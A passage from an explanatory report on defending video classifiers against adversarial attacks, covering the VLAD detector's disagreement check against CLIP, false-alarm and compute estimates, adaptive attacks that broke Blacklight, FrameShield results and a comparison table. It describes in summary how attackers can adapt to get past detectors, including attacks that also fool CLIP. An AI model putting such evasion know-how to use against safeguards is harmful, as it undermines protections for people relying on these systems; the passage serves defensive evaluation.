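
KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose there are three possible actions, and CLIP gives "bowling" 80 per cent and the other two 10 per cent each. If the classifier gives "bowling" 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, α is about 0.04. If an attack makes the classifier give "writing on board" 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, α rises to about 1.94. The detector raises an alert when α exceeds a threshold set using the α values of unaltered clips.

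Mumcu and Yilmaz tested four white-box attacks, including the one-frame and flickering attacks described earlier, on four classifiers using Kinetics-400 clips. Over the 16 combinations, their detector's average AUC was 0.911 and its lowest was 0.837. The next best method, temporal shuffling, averaged 0.645, but it was not designed as a detector. They had converted it into one by comparing the classifier's predictions before and after shuffling. AdvIT, an earlier method that was designed as a detector, averaged 0.552.

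The 0.911 average comes from a version that treats the classifier's top label as certain. With the classifier's actual probabilities, the average was 0.736. The flickering attack often leaves the classifier with little confidence in its wrong answer, so the two sets of probabilities differ less clearly. Treating the wrong label as certain makes the disagreement larger.

Mumcu and Yilmaz expect the detector to work against black-box attacks too, because these are weaker in theory, but their own results give a reason for doubt. The strongest of the four attacks was the easiest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.948, and the flickering attack was the hardest, at 0.884. Weaker attacks may therefore be harder to detect, and only a test on black-box attacks would show whether the detector works against them.

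False alarms could also be a problem. If an operator sets the threshold so that 99.9 per cent of unaltered clips pass, the imaginary city with 1,000 cameras and 8.64 million clips a day would get about 8,640 false alerts daily. The number would probably be higher, because the researchers used only clips that the classifier normally labelled correctly. In everyday use, CLIP's predictions will also differ from the classifier's when one of them makes an ordinary mistake. Some of those alerts would be useful, but they wouldn't indicate an attack.

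The computing load looks manageable. The detector processed 78 to 290 frames a second, depending on the graphics card. If the city checked one 32-frame clip from each camera every ten seconds, it would need about a dozen of the fastest cards tested. The detector doesn't supply the correct label, so operators would also need a plan for flagged clips. A control room could pass them to a person, and a car could rely more on its other sensors, within the limits described earlier.

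### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The success rate of existing attacks against a defence is only a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker can study the defence once it is in use and change the attack. On ImageNet, the success rate against Blacklight was zero in tests with standard attacks and rose to 100 per cent after Feng and colleagues adapted them.

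Blacklight's designers tested it against several countermeasures, including a hypothetical attacker who could estimate every gradient perfectly, and Blacklight still detected 81 to 100 per cent of those attacks. But they overlooked the attack that exploited its rejections. People who test their own defence may miss the same weaknesses they missed when designing it, which is a good reason to have somebody else try to break it.

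The VLAD paper does not include such a test. Mumcu and Yilmaz concede that an attack that also fools VLAD's vision-language model, CLIP, could get past the defence. This is realistic because CLIP is public and the driving attack by Wang, Zhang and colleagues already alters images to mislead it. Pasted footage, as in STDE's targeted attacks, might fool both models without special effort.

FrameShield has been tested more thoroughly. Under two stronger white-box attacks that Nafez and colleagues adapted to anomaly detection, its AUC on UCF-Crime was 72.1 and 71.5 per cent, compared with 78.7. The white-box attacks also did more damage than the black-box ones, as expected. If a black-box attack does more damage, the defence may only be hiding its gradients, and an attacker who doesn't need them can still succeed.

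The table compares the defences. A result marked "inferred" is reasoning from how the defence works, not a measurement.

| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Measured benefit | Cost | Known failure or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without scores | Score-based | Comment attack on C3D: 70.9% to 59.4% | Users can't set their own thresholds | STDE succeeded on every clip using labels |
| Blacklight | Query attacks on images | Five standard attacks reduced to 0% success | Stored fingerprints; may reject popular clips (inferred) | Adapted attack reached 100% on ImageNet; no effect on transfer attacks |
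| PredCoin | Label-only attacks on images | HopSkipJump's median change on ImageNet: 0.6% to 12.2% of the brightness range | Up to 6.31 points of accuracy | No effect on transfer attacks |
| Temporal shuffling | Perturbations that depend on frame order | Comment attack down 19–28 points | Little on Kinetics-400; probably more where order matters (inferred) | FeatureFool still succeeded on 62–66% |
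| Defence patterns | Perturbations in the clip | Comment attack down 21–26 points | A trained pattern for each classifier (inferred) | FeatureFool still succeeded on 64–68% |
| VideoPure | Perturbations in the clip | Better overall than other purification methods | A diffusion model runs on every clip | Patches and captions may survive (inferred) |
| FrameShield | Very faint perturbations in anomaly detection | White-box AUC on UCF-Crime: 9.3% to 78.7% | 7.6 points of AUC on unaltered videos | Training failed at a budget of 1/255 |
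| VLAD | Attacks that make the classifier disagree with CLIP | Average AUC of 0.911 | A second model runs on every clip; false alerts | No test against an attack that also targets CLIP |
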